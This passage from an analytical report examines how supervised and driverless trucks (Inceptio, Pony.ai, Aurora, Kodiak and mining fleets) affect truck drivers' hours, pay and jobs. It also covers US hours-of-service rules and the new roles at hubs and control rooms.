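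The earlier 1,000-mile trip shows how much these categories matter. The driver again comes on duty at 6 a.m. on Monday and averages 55 miles an hour. In the self-driving version of the trip, a person drives the first and last 25 miles and software drives the 950 miles in between. Wages are $28 for each hour on duty, roughly the median driver's annual pay divided by 52 weeks of 40 hours. Carriers usually pay long-haul drivers by the mile, so this hourly rate is only for comparing the cases.

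| In the cab | Delivery on Tuesday | Hours on duty | Wages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solo driver, ordinary truck | 11.40 a.m. | 19.2 | $540 |
| Team of two, ordinary truck | 12.40 a.m. | 18.7 between them | $520 |
| Supervisor, highway hours count as driving | 11.40 a.m. | 19.2 | $540 |
| Supervisor, on duty but not driving on the highway | 11.10 a.m. | 19.2 | $540 |
| Supervisor who may rest on the highway | 12.40 a.m. | 1.4 | $40 |

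The team looks cheap because the table doesn't count time in the sleeper berth. Each member spends almost 19 hours in the truck for about $260, so a carrier would probably have to pay more to attract them.

If the supervisor's highway hours count as driving, the carrier would have to recover the cost of the technology through fuel savings, fewer crashes or lower driver turnover.

Counting the supervisor's time as "on duty but not driving" hardly helps either. The truck can keep going past the 11-hour driving limit, but it reaches the last exit at about 12.15 a.m., more than 18 hours after the supervisor came on duty. That exceeds the 14-hour limit, so the supervisor must take ten hours off before driving the last 25 miles. The carrier could send a local driver to finish the trip, but it would then pay for both a supervisor and part of a transfer-hub system.

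If the supervisor is allowed to rest, the truck arrives as early as it would with a team, and the hours on duty fall by more than 90%. A solo driver would reach the limit of 70 hours on duty in 8 days during the fourth such load, while a resting supervisor would need about 50 loads to reach it, so the limit would have no practical effect on the supervisor.

Nobody would spend 19 hours in a truck for $40, and minimum-wage law might not allow it. If the carrier had to count everything except eight hours of sleep, the federal minimum for the trip would be just under $80, though this is only a rough guide because the law considers pay over a whole week. Even the Arkansas court's 16 hours a day would come to only $116 at the federal rate. At least in states that use the federal minimum, hours-of-service rules therefore seem to matter far more than minimum-wage rulings, which Viscelli thought would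 strongly discourage autopilot. Pay would depend mostly on how much carriers had to offer to attract drivers.

Shorter trips are harder to fit around a night's sleep. Viscelli puts the average truckload trip at 400 to 500 miles. With the same 25 miles of local driving at each end, the software would drive for 6.4 to 8.2 hours, which is too short for the ten-hour break and only sometimes long enough for the seven-hour part of a split break. Viscelli worries that drivers could work at random hours for weeks. FMCSA is preparing two trials for 2027 that would let ordinary drivers pause the 14-hour clock or split their sleeper time differently, according to Heavy Duty Trucking's *Hours of Service Pilot Programs* (2026). If the agency later accepted shorter periods in the berth, more trips would be long enough for a supervisor to take the required rest.

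### Supervised trucks in China

Chinese carriers already use supervised trucks on a large scale, many of them with a system from Inceptio Technology. The company calls the system "L2+", an industry label for advanced Level 2, so the driver remains responsible throughout. Inceptio began commercial pilots in 2021. About 2,000 trucks were using the system when its total distance passed 200 million kilometres, ADAS & Autonomous Vehicle International reported. By November 2025 the total had passed 300 million, according to IDTechEx's *Assisted Driving Systems Are Powering a Million km a Day in China* (2025).

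*Behind the wheel of an Inceptio autonomous truck on a 900km haul* (James, 2024) describes a run from Shanghai to Jinan in February 2024. Shuangying Li, a driver with 12 years' experience, left a Deppon Express depot at 7.58 a.m. and turned the system on when he reached the expressway 17 minutes later. He took over on a windy bridge across the Yangtze and handed back control about ten minutes later. The truck covered 896 kilometres in 12 hours and 51 minutes, with the system engaged for 97.7% of the distance. Li had always shared trips of this length with a second driver, but he made this one alone.

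Inceptio's customers save money largely by dropping the second driver. IDTechEx reports that the 800-kilometre route between Nanchang and Shanghai used to need two trucks and four drivers and now needs one of each, with labour costs down by about 50%. But going from four drivers to one would save 75%. A 50% saving fits a change from two drivers per truck to one, which IDTechEx also mentions and which is more believable. On a 1,300-kilometre route between Guangzhou and Luohe, carriers change drivers at a hub in Wuhan and have gone from six drivers to four. Inceptio says its customers save 20% to 50% on labour. The system adds about 100,000 yuan ($14,000) to the price of a truck.

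Supervision can therefore displace drivers even when every truck still has one. But this saving would be hard to repeat in the United States, where one person already does this work. Li's run was 557 miles, less than the solo driver covers on the first day of the 1,000-mile trip. His trip would fit within the American 14-hour window, though he would have needed nearly two hours of stops to stay under the 11-hour driving limit. American team drivers are at greater risk of displacement, since one person could replace a team in a truck that let its supervisor sleep while it drove.

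Inceptio sees supervision by drivers as temporary. Lincoln Daily News reported in August 2023 that the company hoped regulators would eventually allow fully autonomous trucks so that it could build a fleet of them.

### One driver leading five trucks

Pony.ai, a Chinese developer best known for robotaxis, worked with the heavy-equipment maker SANY to develop trucks for a "1+4" convoy, in which a person drives the lead truck and up to four driverless trucks follow. Electrek's *Convoy* (2026) reports that the companies designed the system for ports and short container hauls, and that SANY thinks an experienced driver at the front will reassure regulators and help with unusual traffic.

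Chinese authorities approved truck platooning in stages. Gasgoo's *Pony.ai approved for autonomous truck platooning test* describes an early permit for tests on an expressway between Beijing and Tianjin, with empty driver's seats in the following trucks. By April 2026, Pony.ai had permits for two expressways in the area, with a safety operator in the lead truck and nobody in the cabs behind, according to AAP's *Pony.ai Drives Commercialization at Scale with Lower-Cost Robotaxis*.

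Pony.ai had around 200 trucks of all kinds in November 2025. In August 2026 it expected 500 to 1,000 of its newest heavy trucks to be working on highways, in ports and in bulk haulage within two to three years, according to its *Scaling Autonomous Freight* (2026). Those trucks can run alone as well as in convoys, so the target doesn't show how many drivers Pony.ai will need to lead convoys. Based on trials, the company projects that a full convoy would cut the cost per kilometre by 29% (AAP's *Pony.ai Announces Gen-4 Autonomous Truck Lineup*).

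trans.info presents the convoy as a change in the driver's role, from driving one truck to supervising up to five. It is also a cut of 80% in the number of drivers for the same trucks. The lead driver's job could be a good one, since it needs experience and keeps driving skills in use. But convoys only suit freight that leaves in large batches for one destination, and under American rules the whole convoy would have to stop when the lead driver ran out of hours.

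### How well do truckers supervise?

There is little research on truck drivers who supervise automation. In the largest road study, Inceptio and a group of academics monitored fatigue on 134 commercial trips covering nearly 120,000 kilometres. Drivers supervising the automated system had 35% less physiological fatigue and 11% less psychological fatigue than conventional drivers, according to Heavy Duty Trucking.

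The trips averaged about 900 kilometres, so the study covered long days on real roads. People plausibly tire less when they do not have to steer and brake for hours. However, Inceptio sells the system, and fatigue is only part of the problem. A relaxed driver can also be inattentive, like the airline pilots whose thoughts wandered more when the automation was on. The 35% reduction also does not show that one person can safely drive a route alone that two people used to share, because that driver may be less tired in each hour but spend about twice as many hours at the wheel.

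The crash figures are more reassuring. IDTechEx reports up to 94% fewer accidents than with manual driving. It also reports insurance payouts below 10% of premiums in fleets that Inceptio monitors, compared with about 90% across Chinese trucking. These numbers come from Inceptio, the insurance data are limited, and carriers may give the new trucks to their better drivers. Still, such results would be unlikely if supervising drivers were constantly missing hazards.

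FMCSA has commissioned the Virginia Tech Transportation Institute to study questions that matter for American rules, and *Safety Impacts of Human-Automated Driving System (ADS) Team Driving Applications* (FMCSA, 2024) sets out the design. About 80 truck drivers will each spend 17 hours at the institute, most of it in a heavy-truck simulator. Researchers will randomly assign them to one of four arrangements: a driver in a self-driving truck, a driver leading a self-driving truck, a driver working with a remote assistant, or a remote driver. Control will pass between person and software every few hours. Cameras will track where the drivers look, and a three-minute reaction test before and after each drive will measure alertness. The researchers also want to know when a driver can safely leave the seat.

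An FMCSA official expects carriers to seek exemptions from the hours-of-service rules for trucks where a person and software take turns driving, and the study's results could support those requests (FreightWaves' *FMCSA sees potential for human-autonomous team driver regulations*). But in November 2025, the U.S. Department of Transportation's *Safety Impacts of Human-Automated Driving Systems Team Driving Applications (ADS-Teams)* still described the data collection as future work. The study will also provide little evidence about sudden emergencies, because the simulated Level 4 truck never prompts the driver for an unplanned takeover.

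A second FMCSA simulator study would address that gap at lower levels of automation by examining how distraction, training and the transfer of control affect 100 drivers in simulated Level 2 and Level 3 trucks. The White House budget office was still reviewing the plan in February 2026, according to FCCR's *FMCSA to Conduct Study on Driver Behavior in Autonomous Trucks* (2026). FCCR's *FMCSA to Study How Truckers Work With Automated Driving Tech* quotes FMCSA's concern that a Level 3 driver busy with something else may not know what is happening on the road when the truck signals the driver to take over.

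Most of the evidence on how quickly drivers can take back control comes from cars. Drivers in experiments typically need a few seconds, though some take much longer. A truck at highway speed covers hundreds of feet in that time, and a loaded truck then needs far more distance than a car to stop. A driver woken in the berth would be groggy, like a pilot woken from a rest, and slower still. A truck whose driver is allowed to sleep has to be able to stop safely by itself, which makes it a Level 4 truck that could in principle run with nobody on board.

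### An easier job or a worse one?

Developers disagreed about this job years before any of them ran driverless trucks commercially. In Transport Topics' *How Drivers and Autonomous Trucks Could Work Together to Move Freight*, from around 2018, Chuck Price of TuSimple compared the software to "a copilot that never falls asleep". He also thought a truck that kept moving while the driver rested could travel more slowly and save about 15% on fuel. Alex Rodrigues, the head of Embark, thought drivers would hate the arrangement because they would be sleeping in a moving truck, taking calls at random and "kind of on all the time". His objection is serious, though he also had a commercial reason to raise it, because Embark was promoting transfer hubs.

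Viscelli agrees with Rodrigues and goes further. He predicts that autopilot would make the job less skilled and break the working day into short stretches of local driving and other tasks. He fears that without new rules, drivers could become lonely, sleep-deprived and "poorly paid attendants to robots". He bases this on what happened after deregulation in 1980. Satellite tracking let managers direct drivers minute by minute, and automatic gearboxes later made it easier to hire beginners. Carriers used both to keep pay down, while drivers spent longer on the road and weren't paid for much of their waiting time.

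The Chinese evidence partly supports him. Supervising seems less tiring per hour than driving, but Inceptio's customers have used that to give one driver the work of two. Li's day was probably easier than a day alone in an ordinary truck, but it is much less clear that it was easier than splitting the driving with a colleague.

His prediction about skill is less convincing, because software takes over the long, steady miles and leaves the driver with city streets, tight docks and bad weather, which are usually the harder parts of the job. A beginner in the cab would still have to back a trailer into a crowded yard. Drivers' skills could fade with less practice, as pilots' did, but the remaining work still requires skill.

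Current law protects American drivers' pay better than Viscelli feared, at least at Levels 2 and 3. The driver is driving for the whole trip, so the hours limits still apply and the carrier has little reason to pay less. Pay could fall at Level 4 if FMCSA lets drivers log highway hours as rest. One person could then stay with a truck for weeks, and the federal minimum wage would do little to keep pay up.

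Viscelli also expected carriers to choose autopilot if governments did nothing. FMCSA has yet to settle the rules, but developers in Texas have gone ahead with trucks that carry nobody. His reasoning helps explain why, since a supervisor who is always on duty costs as much as a driver and makes the truck stop just as often. Better software probably mattered at least as much, because it made even a badly paid attendant unnecessary. A law requiring a person on board, which unions have sought in California, would not by itself make carriers pay for every hour that person spends in the cab.

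## Aurora's driverless trucks in Texas and the people who work around them

In spring 2025 Aurora, a Pittsburgh-based developer, began hauling freight between Dallas and Houston with nobody at the wheel. It was the first company to do this commercially with heavy trucks on US public highways. Within weeks Aurora put a person back in the driver's seat at the request of the trucks' manufacturer, and it did not haul freight with the seat empty again until July 2026. Aurora has therefore operated with empty cabs for only a short time, which limits the evidence on how driverless trucks affect jobs.

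### The return and removal of the observer

Aurora carried the first loads in Peterbilt tractors for Uber Freight, a freight broker, and Hirschbach Motor Lines, a refrigerated carrier. A couple of weeks after the launch, Peterbilt's parent company, Paccar, asked Aurora to bring back observers because the trucks contained prototype parts, according to Transport Topics' *Aurora advances third-generation hardware work* (2026). Aurora agreed, though it maintained that the trucks were safe without anyone in the driver's seat. The software continued to do all the driving.

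Texas law did not require these observers. Aurora employed them because Paccar, which supplied the trucks, was cautious about its product, and Aurora set out to end their jobs by switching suppliers. In October 2025, Aurora (2025) announced that it was testing tractors from another manufacturer, International, and planned to haul freight in them without an observer in the second quarter of 2026. Roush, an engineering company, fits each tractor with Aurora's sensors and computer, and with controls that let the software steer and brake electronically. Lockridge (2026) reported in *Aurora Rolls Out Next Generation of Driverless Trucks for Commercial Freight* that the new trucks started on the Dallas–Houston route in July 2026, about three weeks late, with no one behind the wheel. A few days later, Paccar's chief executive, Preston Feight, said the company still had no plans to take drivers out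 of its autonomous trucks.

There were probably no more than a few dozen observers, since Aurora had at most about ten driverless trucks during this period. Each truck may have created work for more people than an ordinary one. The trucks working for Werner, a large carrier, averaged more than 4,000 miles a week in spring 2026, according to Aurora's *First Quarter 2026 Shareholder Letter* (2026). At 55 miles an hour, that is about 73 hours of driving, too much for one person, so observers presumably worked in shifts. The job was still insecure, because Aurora could do without observers as soon as it had a different truck.

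### Routes, miles and trucks

In October 2025 Aurora added a 600-mile route from Fort Worth to El Paso. Trucking Dive (2025), citing Aurora, reported that carriers find the route hard to staff and that drivers struggle to finish it in a day. By February 2026 Aurora had also cleared its software to drive between El Paso and Phoenix, extending the run from Fort Worth to more than 1,000 miles, according to its *Fourth Quarter 2025 Shareholder Letter* (2026). On a trip that long, a driverless truck could arrive about 11 hours before a solo driver.

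The same software let the trucks run in rain, fog and heavy wind. Bad weather had restricted driverless operations in Texas roughly 40% of the time during 2025, which would have made it hard for any carrier to do without drivers on those routes. In March 2026 Aurora cleared the route between Dallas and Laredo, on the Mexican border, for driverless runs, six weeks after its first supervised runs there. It had ten driverless routes by July.

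Aurora (2026) told investors that its trucks had covered nearly 440,000 driverless miles by the end of June 2026. The company counts a mile as driverless if the software does all the driving without a safety driver, even when an observer is on board. The driver's seat was empty only for the first few weeks, so someone rode along for nearly all of those miles.

Aurora's total for commercial miles includes trips with a safety driver, who watches the software and takes over if necessary. The total passed 5.3 million in April 2026, of which 370,000, or about 7%, were driverless. Over the previous three months, Aurora added roughly 800,000 commercial miles, including 120,000 driverless ones, so safety drivers were still behind the wheel for about 85% of the new miles.

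Aurora reports no collisions that it attributes to its software. This record is encouraging but weak evidence about serious crashes, because heavy trucks in the United States are involved in a fatal crash only about once every 57 million miles.

The effect on employment so far must be tiny. An ordinary long-haul truck covers around 100,000 miles a year, so Aurora's 440,000 driverless miles in 14 months equal roughly the work of four full-time drivers. Aurora was also paying observers to sit in the trucks. The miles driven with safety drivers in early 2026 equaled the work of about 27 drivers.

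Those numbers would change quickly if Aurora met its target of 200 driverless trucks by the end of 2026. It had five in October 2025 and ten in December, as planned, then cut the fleet in early 2026 to test new routes and prepare for the International trucks. In late July, Transport Topics reported that Aurora was operating 25 trucks, only a handful of them new Internationals. Aurora expected to have 20 to 25 driverless trucks by the end of September, so the 25 in July probably included some with a person on board.

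This schedule left at least 175 trucks for the last three months of the year, or about 14 a week. Roush was preparing to build 20 a week, so the target was possible in theory, but a one-month delay would have been enough to miss it. It is unclear how many trucks Aurora had by early December.

Aurora expects each of Werner's trucks to run more than 225,000 miles a year. If all 200 trucks ran that much, they would do as much driving as about 450 people. That would be a large change for some companies in Texas, but 450 people are only about 0.02% of the country's heavy-truck drivers.

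### One load from yard to yard

Suppose a wholesaler in Fort Worth sends a trailer of dry goods to Phoenix through transfer hubs. A local driver checks that the load is secure, drops the trailer at the first hub and leaves with another.

A hub operator then does much of what a long-haul driver would do before setting off. According to Transport Topics' *How Self-Driving Trucks Could Create New Jobs*, written before the Texas launch, the operator couples the trailer to the driverless tractor, inspects both, fills the fuel tank, tops up the exhaust fluid and drives the truck to its departure point. The truck "can't fuel itself," said Don Lepard, who was director of operations at Kodiak, another developer.

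The inspection is stricter than a driver's usual check. The Commercial Vehicle Safety Alliance, which brings together truck inspectors from across North America, introduced a standard for driverless trucks in 2022. Under it, a worker who has passed a 40-hour course inspects the truck, which may leave only if it has no defects. The inspection is due again every 24 hours on the road, so a truck can complete the run to Phoenix, which takes about 18 hours, without another one. The standard is meant to replace routine roadside inspections, where an officer would expect to find a driver.

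At the fleet's operations centre, a mission manager checks the weather and the route and clears the truck to leave. A remote assistant can help if the truck meets something unusual on the road, such as a queue behind a crash.

In spring 2026, Aurora was still testing stops at weigh stations and fuel pumps with a person supervising in the truck. In its truck-stop pilots, the software drives the truck to and from the pump, and the truck stop's staff handle the fuel. Aurora wants the truck to notify staff automatically when it arrives so that they can secure, fill and release it. A tractor that gets 7 miles to the gallon needs about 143 gallons to reach Phoenix, and many can carry more than that, so this load could probably get there on the fuel from the hub. Truck-stop fuelling will matter more on longer routes and for trucks that turn round quickly.

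If a tyre or a sensor fails in the desert, the truck pulls over and uses warning beacons on the cab instead of roadside triangles, and the operations centre sends a mechanic. Lepard said a technician could swap one of Kodiak's sensor units in about the time it takes to change a tyre. Small faults could still become more expensive, because a mechanic may have to travel a hundred miles to replace a bulb that a driver could sometimes replace at the roadside.

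In Phoenix, a second hub operator inspects the truck and uncouples the trailer. Another local driver takes the trailer to the customer, backs it up to the dock, deals with any dispute about the goods and gets the signature.

### Hub staff, inspectors and technicians

Developers describe these jobs in detail but rarely publish how many there are or what they pay. Suppose a hub worker spends an hour on the truck at each end. The trip to Phoenix would create two hours of hub work, and the two local drivers would do another four. A long-haul driver would have spent about nineteen hours on duty. Truck stops, operations centres and repair shops would add some work, but the total would still be well short of the hours lost.

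Developers also have good reason to keep the new jobs simple. Andrew Culhane of Torc Robotics told Transport Topics that dispatching driverless trucks would be much like dispatching ordinary ones, and that people overestimate how much retraining it would take. Lepard wanted any standard technician to be able to maintain the trucks after a little extra training. Peter Doty, who coordinated an industry group on maintenance, thought driverless trucks would make technicians considerably more important. He said they would no longer be able to discuss a problem with the driver, but would gain a "pretty capable partner" in the truck's sensors and diagnostics. Lepard and Doty could both be right, since swapping a sensor may be easy while the backup braking and steering systems take more expertise.

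A job that is easy to enter would help truckers who need new work, but the ease of entry would also limit its pay. Diesel technicians earned a median of about $60,000 in 2024, slightly more than truck drivers, but a driver would first have to learn the trade. Truck-stop attendants generally earn much less than either. Fuelling driverless trucks may also create few new jobs, because existing truck-stop staff are likely to do it as an extra task.

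Former drivers fill some of the new jobs. Lepard said they were especially useful as hub operators because they already knew how to inspect a truck and how the industry worked. Safety drivers need a commercial licence, so all of them are qualified truckers. It is unclear how many hub workers used to drive for a living.

Lee White, a consultant, expected safety drivers to have long-term jobs because developers would always be testing new routes and features. Aurora's progress since then gives some reason to doubt this, as it needed only six weeks of supervised driving to clear the 400-mile route to Laredo. There will be more routes to test, but each may provide less work than the last.

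Aurora announced a training programme, Aurora Works, in spring 2026 and promised to invest in partnerships with educational institutions and in technical training for new jobs in autonomous trucking. Its May shareholder letter gave no budget, number of places or results for the programme, so there is no evidence yet that it helps displaced drivers. To show that it does, Aurora would need to report how many truckers enrolled, what jobs they got and whether they earned as much as before.

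Aurora currently organises most of the work around its trucks. It owns and runs them, "effectively" as a trucking company working under its partners' flag, MarketBeat reported in March 2026. From 2027 it plans to move to contracts under which carriers own the trucks, and some of the jobs may move to the carriers too. A carrier could then offer inspection or yard work to its own drivers, which is harder while another company employs the people at the hub.

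### Do carriers' drivers get better routes?

Aurora's customers usually present driverless trucks as good for their existing drivers. Richard Stocking, the head of Hirschbach, said that Aurora would take the "lengthier, less desirable routes" and give drivers more flexibility. Susan Adzick, president of McLane Restaurant, which supplies restaurants, said that its drivers would focus on last-mile deliveries and continue to represent the company to customers. Both statements came from executives, in Aurora's May 2026 letter to shareholders, and neither included a headcount, a change in hiring or the number of drivers who had moved to a new route.

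McLane's claim is the easier one to believe. Restaurant deliveries involve many stops, tight spaces and unloading by hand. A truck that can only drive cannot do most of that, so these deliveries will still need people if Aurora handles the highway runs between warehouses. But this shows only that McLane will keep its restaurant delivery drivers. The drivers who used to work between warehouses might not want a job with more lifting, and there might not be enough of those jobs for all of them.

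Hirschbach's claim depends on which routes Aurora takes. Fort Worth to El Paso fits it well, since carriers have trouble finding people to drive that route. Dallas to Houston fits poorly because it is about 240 miles each way, so a driver can make the round trip in under nine hours of driving and sleep at home, which many long-haul truckers say they want. Aurora started there because the route was busy and suited its software. A developer adding routes has little reason to avoid the ones drivers like.

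The carrier also needs enough better routes for the drivers it displaces. Twenty driverless trucks, each running 225,000 miles a year, would do the work of about 45 drivers. To move all 45 to shorter routes, the carrier must win more local freight or wait for other drivers to leave. Waiting is quite realistic because so many drivers quit. At average turnover, a for-hire carrier with 1,000 drivers could absorb all 45 in five to six weeks. Its drivers might then truthfully report that nobody had lost a job to a truck, although the company would employ 45 fewer people.

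Aurora has so far had too few trucks to test this. Before July 2026 it had about ten at most, spread among several customers. Even if Hirschbach and McLane opened their personnel records, an effect that small would be hard to distinguish from normal turnover.

Several customers say they want the trucks so they can grow. Charger Logistics plans to add capacity between Dallas and Laredo, and another carrier, Value Truck, wants more loads on that route and between Fort Worth and Phoenix. Growth could protect drivers at those companies, but it does not by itself create more freight. If Charger wins a load because its truck can run all night, another carrier or owner-operator may lose it. The displaced drivers could therefore work for companies that have never bought a driverless truck, and a survey of Aurora's customers would miss them.

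### Direct runs and the local jobs that hubs would create

Before the launch, developers often told truckers that transfer hubs would create local driving jobs. White compared this to the growth of rail containers. He said that truckers had feared trains would take their work, but that jobs hauling containers to and from rail yards became some of the most popular in the industry, with regular hours and more time at home.

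The comparison with rail works only if the automated part of the trip cannot reach the customer. Somebody has to drive a container from the rail yard to its destination, but a driverless truck can leave the highway. Aurora's trucks already drive 7 miles of ordinary roads to and from the highway in Houston. The company is giving priority to runs between customers' facilities, which in May 2026 it expected to bring in most of that year's revenue.

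The financial reason is clearest on shorter routes. The table uses the same speed, inspection time and local legs as the earlier 1,000-mile example. Distances are approximate, and the figures for an ordinary truck leave out time at the docks.

| Route | Miles | Driver hours, ordinary truck | Driver hours, transfer hubs | Driver hours, endpoint operation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dallas–Houston | 240 | 4.9 | 4 | 0 |
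| Dallas–Laredo | 400 | 7.8 | 4 | 0 |
| Fort Worth–El Paso | 600 | 11.4 | 4 | 0 |
| Fort Worth–Phoenix | 1,000 | 19.2 | 4 | 0 |

Hubs save less than an hour of drivers' time between Dallas and Houston, which would hardly cover the cost of the yards. Carriers therefore have the least reason to use hubs on the routes where hubs protect the most jobs. Endpoint operation makes these routes attractive to automate by removing the four hours of work that would have gone to local drivers.

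In endpoint operation, people still have to couple and inspect the truck, but a customer's yard staff may be able to do this between other tasks. Aurora is also preparing its software to drive inside yards belonging to Hirschbach, Werner and Detmar Logistics, where it would take over some of the slow manoeuvring. Early in 2026, Aurora began supervised runs for Hirschbach between Dallas and Laredo, carrying berries for Driscoll's.

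Detmar's operation has gone furthest. The company hauls sand that oil producers pump into wells to hold cracks in the rock open. The 60-mile route runs from Detmar's facility in Midland, Texas, to a sand mine in Monahans, and 80% of it is on an interstate. Under a hub system, local drivers would handle the other 12 miles, but by late July 2026 Aurora's trucks were making the whole trip with nobody behind the wheel.

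The route was never long-haul work, and its drivers could go home after every shift, as automation is supposed to let drivers do elsewhere. Aurora plans to run each truck for more than 20 hours a day, or at least 140 hours over a full week. That is three and a half times a 40-hour week, and more than two drivers could legally drive under the limit of 60 hours on duty in 7 days.

Aurora expects the trucks to double the amount of sand Detmar can move, and oil producers increasingly operate around the clock. Detmar could keep all its current drivers if demand grows that much, but otherwise each driverless truck could replace two or three of them.

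Endpoint operation works best where many loads travel between the same two places and both have room for the truck and staff to receive it. A carrier that delivers to hundreds of small shops would have to prepare hundreds of sites, so it has a stronger reason to keep local drivers. But those jobs largely exist already. Developers promised that new local jobs would come from large, regular shippers near highways, and Aurora is connecting those shippers' facilities first.

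## Control rooms for driverless trucks: mines, oilfields and highways

Aurora's fleet is still too small to show how many people a large driverless operation needs. Mines have used driverless trucks for longer. Rio Tinto began testing driverless haul trucks in 2008 at an iron ore mine in the Pilbara, a remote region of Western Australia, and mining companies there now run hundreds of them. People in control rooms more than a thousand kilometres away oversee much of the work.

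### Driverless trucks in the Pilbara

A haul truck carries rock from a digger to a crusher or waste dump, often more than 200 tonnes at a time, on the mine's own roads. Australia had 975 of the nearly 1,600 driverless haul trucks in the world's surface mines in May 2023, according to S&P Global (2023). A year earlier, driverless haul trucks were working at 25 Australian mines and 19 elsewhere. Most of the Australian trucks are in the Pilbara.

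Komatsu, a Japanese manufacturer, agreed in 2011 to supply Rio Tinto with 150 driverless trucks and delivered the 300th about thirteen years later, according to AlCircle's *Rio Tinto welcomes 300th Komatsu autonomous haulage truck at Pilbara operations, WA*. Pitts, in the mining magazine Skillings, puts Rio Tinto's Pilbara fleet at more than 130, which is probably an old figure. He also describes a fleet of 33 at the Bagdad copper mine in Arizona and 100 battery-powered trucks without cabs at the Yimin coal mine in China. A company that uses trucks without cabs is committed to automation, because it can't put a driver or an observer back in them. Aurora put someone back in its trucks at Paccar's request.

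A central computer assigns each truck a route and a turn at the digger. Other vehicles in the area carry transmitters so the system can track them. Controllers open and close roads on the digital map, move loading areas as the digging advances and respond to alerts. If a truck stops for a rock on the road, someone in the pit drives over to look, and the truck sets off again once the road is clear. The controller's job is closer to a dispatcher's than a driver's. The job also depends on conditions that don't exist on any highway, because the mine's operator decides who may use the roads and a truck can wait when something is in the way.

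Rio Tinto, BHP and Fortescue, the three largest iron ore producers in the Pilbara, all have control centres in Perth, the state capital. Rio Tinto's is about 1,500 kilometres from its mines. The location suits the many mine workers who live in Perth and fly to the mines for a week or more at a time, because as controllers they can go home after every shift. But it moves jobs too far away for people who live in Pilbara towns to commute.

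### How many driving jobs the mines removed

A haul truck that runs day and night needs three or four drivers, depending on the roster. Australia's 975 driverless trucks would have needed roughly 3,000 to 4,000 drivers. That is an estimate of the driving work that software now does. Many fewer people lost a job. Some mines never hired drivers for these trucks. Rio Tinto's Gudai-Darri mine, for example, opened in 2022 with a driverless fleet.

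Mining companies have generally promised to retrain drivers or move them to other work, and Rio Tinto helped a Perth college develop qualifications in operating automated equipment. Good figures are hard to find on how many drivers took up the offer, what they earned afterwards, and how many trucks each controller handles. Western Australia's mines employed far more people in the early 2020s than in 2008, which must have made it easier to place former drivers. As with airline pilots, employment grew for reasons other than automation, mainly China's demand for iron ore.

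In January 2018 the Canadian company Suncor Energy said it would introduce more than 150 driverless trucks at its oil sands mines in Alberta over six years, and that it expected to need about 400 fewer equipment operators. That is roughly 2.7 jobs per truck, which fits well with three or four drivers per truck, less some new jobs in control and maintenance. Suncor's figure was a forecast, however, and does not show how many people it eventually dismissed.

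The number of jobs per truck is high because the trucks hardly ever stop. An ordinary long-haul truck usually has one driver and is parked while that driver sleeps, so automating it removes only one job at first. If the driverless truck then runs twice as many miles, it does the work of two drivers.

### Kodiak's sand trucks for Atlas

The closest American counterpart to the mines is in the Permian Basin, an oil-producing region of Texas and New Mexico. Atlas Energy Solutions supplies sand to oil producers there, and since December 2024 it has moved some of that sand in driverless trucks with software from Kodiak, a California developer. The trucks run at low speed, largely on private roads.

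Atlas owns and operates the trucks. In FleetOwner's *40,000 driverless hours and counting*, Michael Wiesinger, Kodiak's chief operating officer, calls this the first publicly known commercial deployment of its kind. Under Kodiak's Driver as a Service contract, the carrier owns the truck and pays Kodiak for the automated driving. Aurora, by contrast, still owns and runs its trucks. Because Atlas runs its own trucks, it decides who loads, fuels and inspects them, and could give that work to its former drivers.

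Kodiak AI also has a staffed command centre. Under the emergency plan it filed with the Texas authorities, police and fire crews should check that the truck has stopped and its beacons are flashing, approach from the passenger side and phone the centre. A remote worker then deals with them, as a driver would at the roadside. But Kodiak does not need someone to watch each truck all the time. It told investors in early 2026 that the trucks had "no required remote monitor", according to MarketBeat's *Kodiak AI CEO*.

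Atlas had two driverless trucks at the start of 2025 and ten by the end of that September, according to Kodiak AI. Wallace's *Kodiak AI Q3 Earnings Call Highlights* (2026) reports that Atlas had 37 a year later, and that Kodiak expected it to have in the mid-40s by the end of 2026 and 100 by the middle of 2027. By the end of September 2026 the trucks had completed about 58,000 paid driverless hours, according to the Chinese financial site 中财网's *Kodiak安全报告更新 2026推IKEA无人高速货运* (2026). That equals about 28 years of 40-hour weeks, or the work of an average of 15 full-time drivers since the first delivery. The current driver equivalent must be higher, because most of the trucks arrived in 2026.

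It is unclear how Atlas's staffing has changed. Any change in its number of drivers would be hard to interpret, because in early 2025 Atlas opened a 42-mile conveyor belt that carries sand from Texas into New Mexico and also replaces truck trips. Demand for sand also rises and falls with drilling. The effect of the driverless trucks should become easier to see if Atlas reaches 100 of them. If each worked 140 hours a week, as Aurora plans for the sand trucks it runs for Detmar, together they would work as many hours as 350 full-time drivers.

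### Kodiak's highway launch

Kodiak planned to start driverless highway service by the end of 2026, but on December 1 it was still approaching its highway debut, according to Fisher (2026) in *Inside Kodiak AI's push toward driverless long-haul freight*.

The first customer is IKEA. Five trucks with nobody on board are to run every day on 219 miles of Interstate 45, between Dallas and Houston. That stretch is only part of the route from IKEA's distribution centre in Baytown to its store in Frisco, so people will presumably drive the rest, as they would with transfer hubs. If each truck made two round trips a day, the five would do the highway work of about 14 drivers working five-day weeks.

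Kodiak tracks its progress with an Autonomy Readiness Measure, the share of its safety case that the company judges complete (Heavy Duty Trucking, *Kodiak*, 2026). A safety case sets out the argument and evidence that a system can drive safely in given conditions. The measure rose from 78% in November 2025 (MarketBeat, 2025) to 93% at the end of August 2026 (Kodiak AI, 2026) and 99% by early November. A score of 99% does not mean that the trucks are 99% safe. Kodiak assesses its own work, and the last items include checks on the primary and backup controls, which are among the most important.

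By late September, Kodiak's trucks were completing the Dallas–Houston run without the observer taking control, according to Heavy Duty Trucking's *Kodiak Targets Dallas–Houston for Driverless Trucks* (2026). Kodiak also uses trucks with safety drivers on board to haul freight for J.B. Hunt, Werner and other carriers. The launch therefore looks likely around the planned date, though a delay of a few weeks would not be surprising, given Aurora's experience with its International trucks.

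The later targets are much less certain. Kodiak wants 200 driverless trucks in commercial operation by the end of 2027 and 5,000 by the end of 2029. The carrier DTL Transport has signed a binding agreement for 75. But Wallace reports that Don Burnette, Kodiak's founder, could not yet say in detail how the company would build all 5,000. Kodiak had $114 million at the end of September and expected to use $42 million to $44 million in the following three months. At that rate the money would last about eight months, so the plan depends on raising more.

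Kodiak expects its 200 trucks to bring in more than $50 million a year. That is over $250,000 per truck, more than four times the median truck driver's pay. Customers would be unlikely to pay that much for a truck that did one driver's work, so the target makes sense only if each truck runs far more than an ordinary one.

### What a remote assistant does

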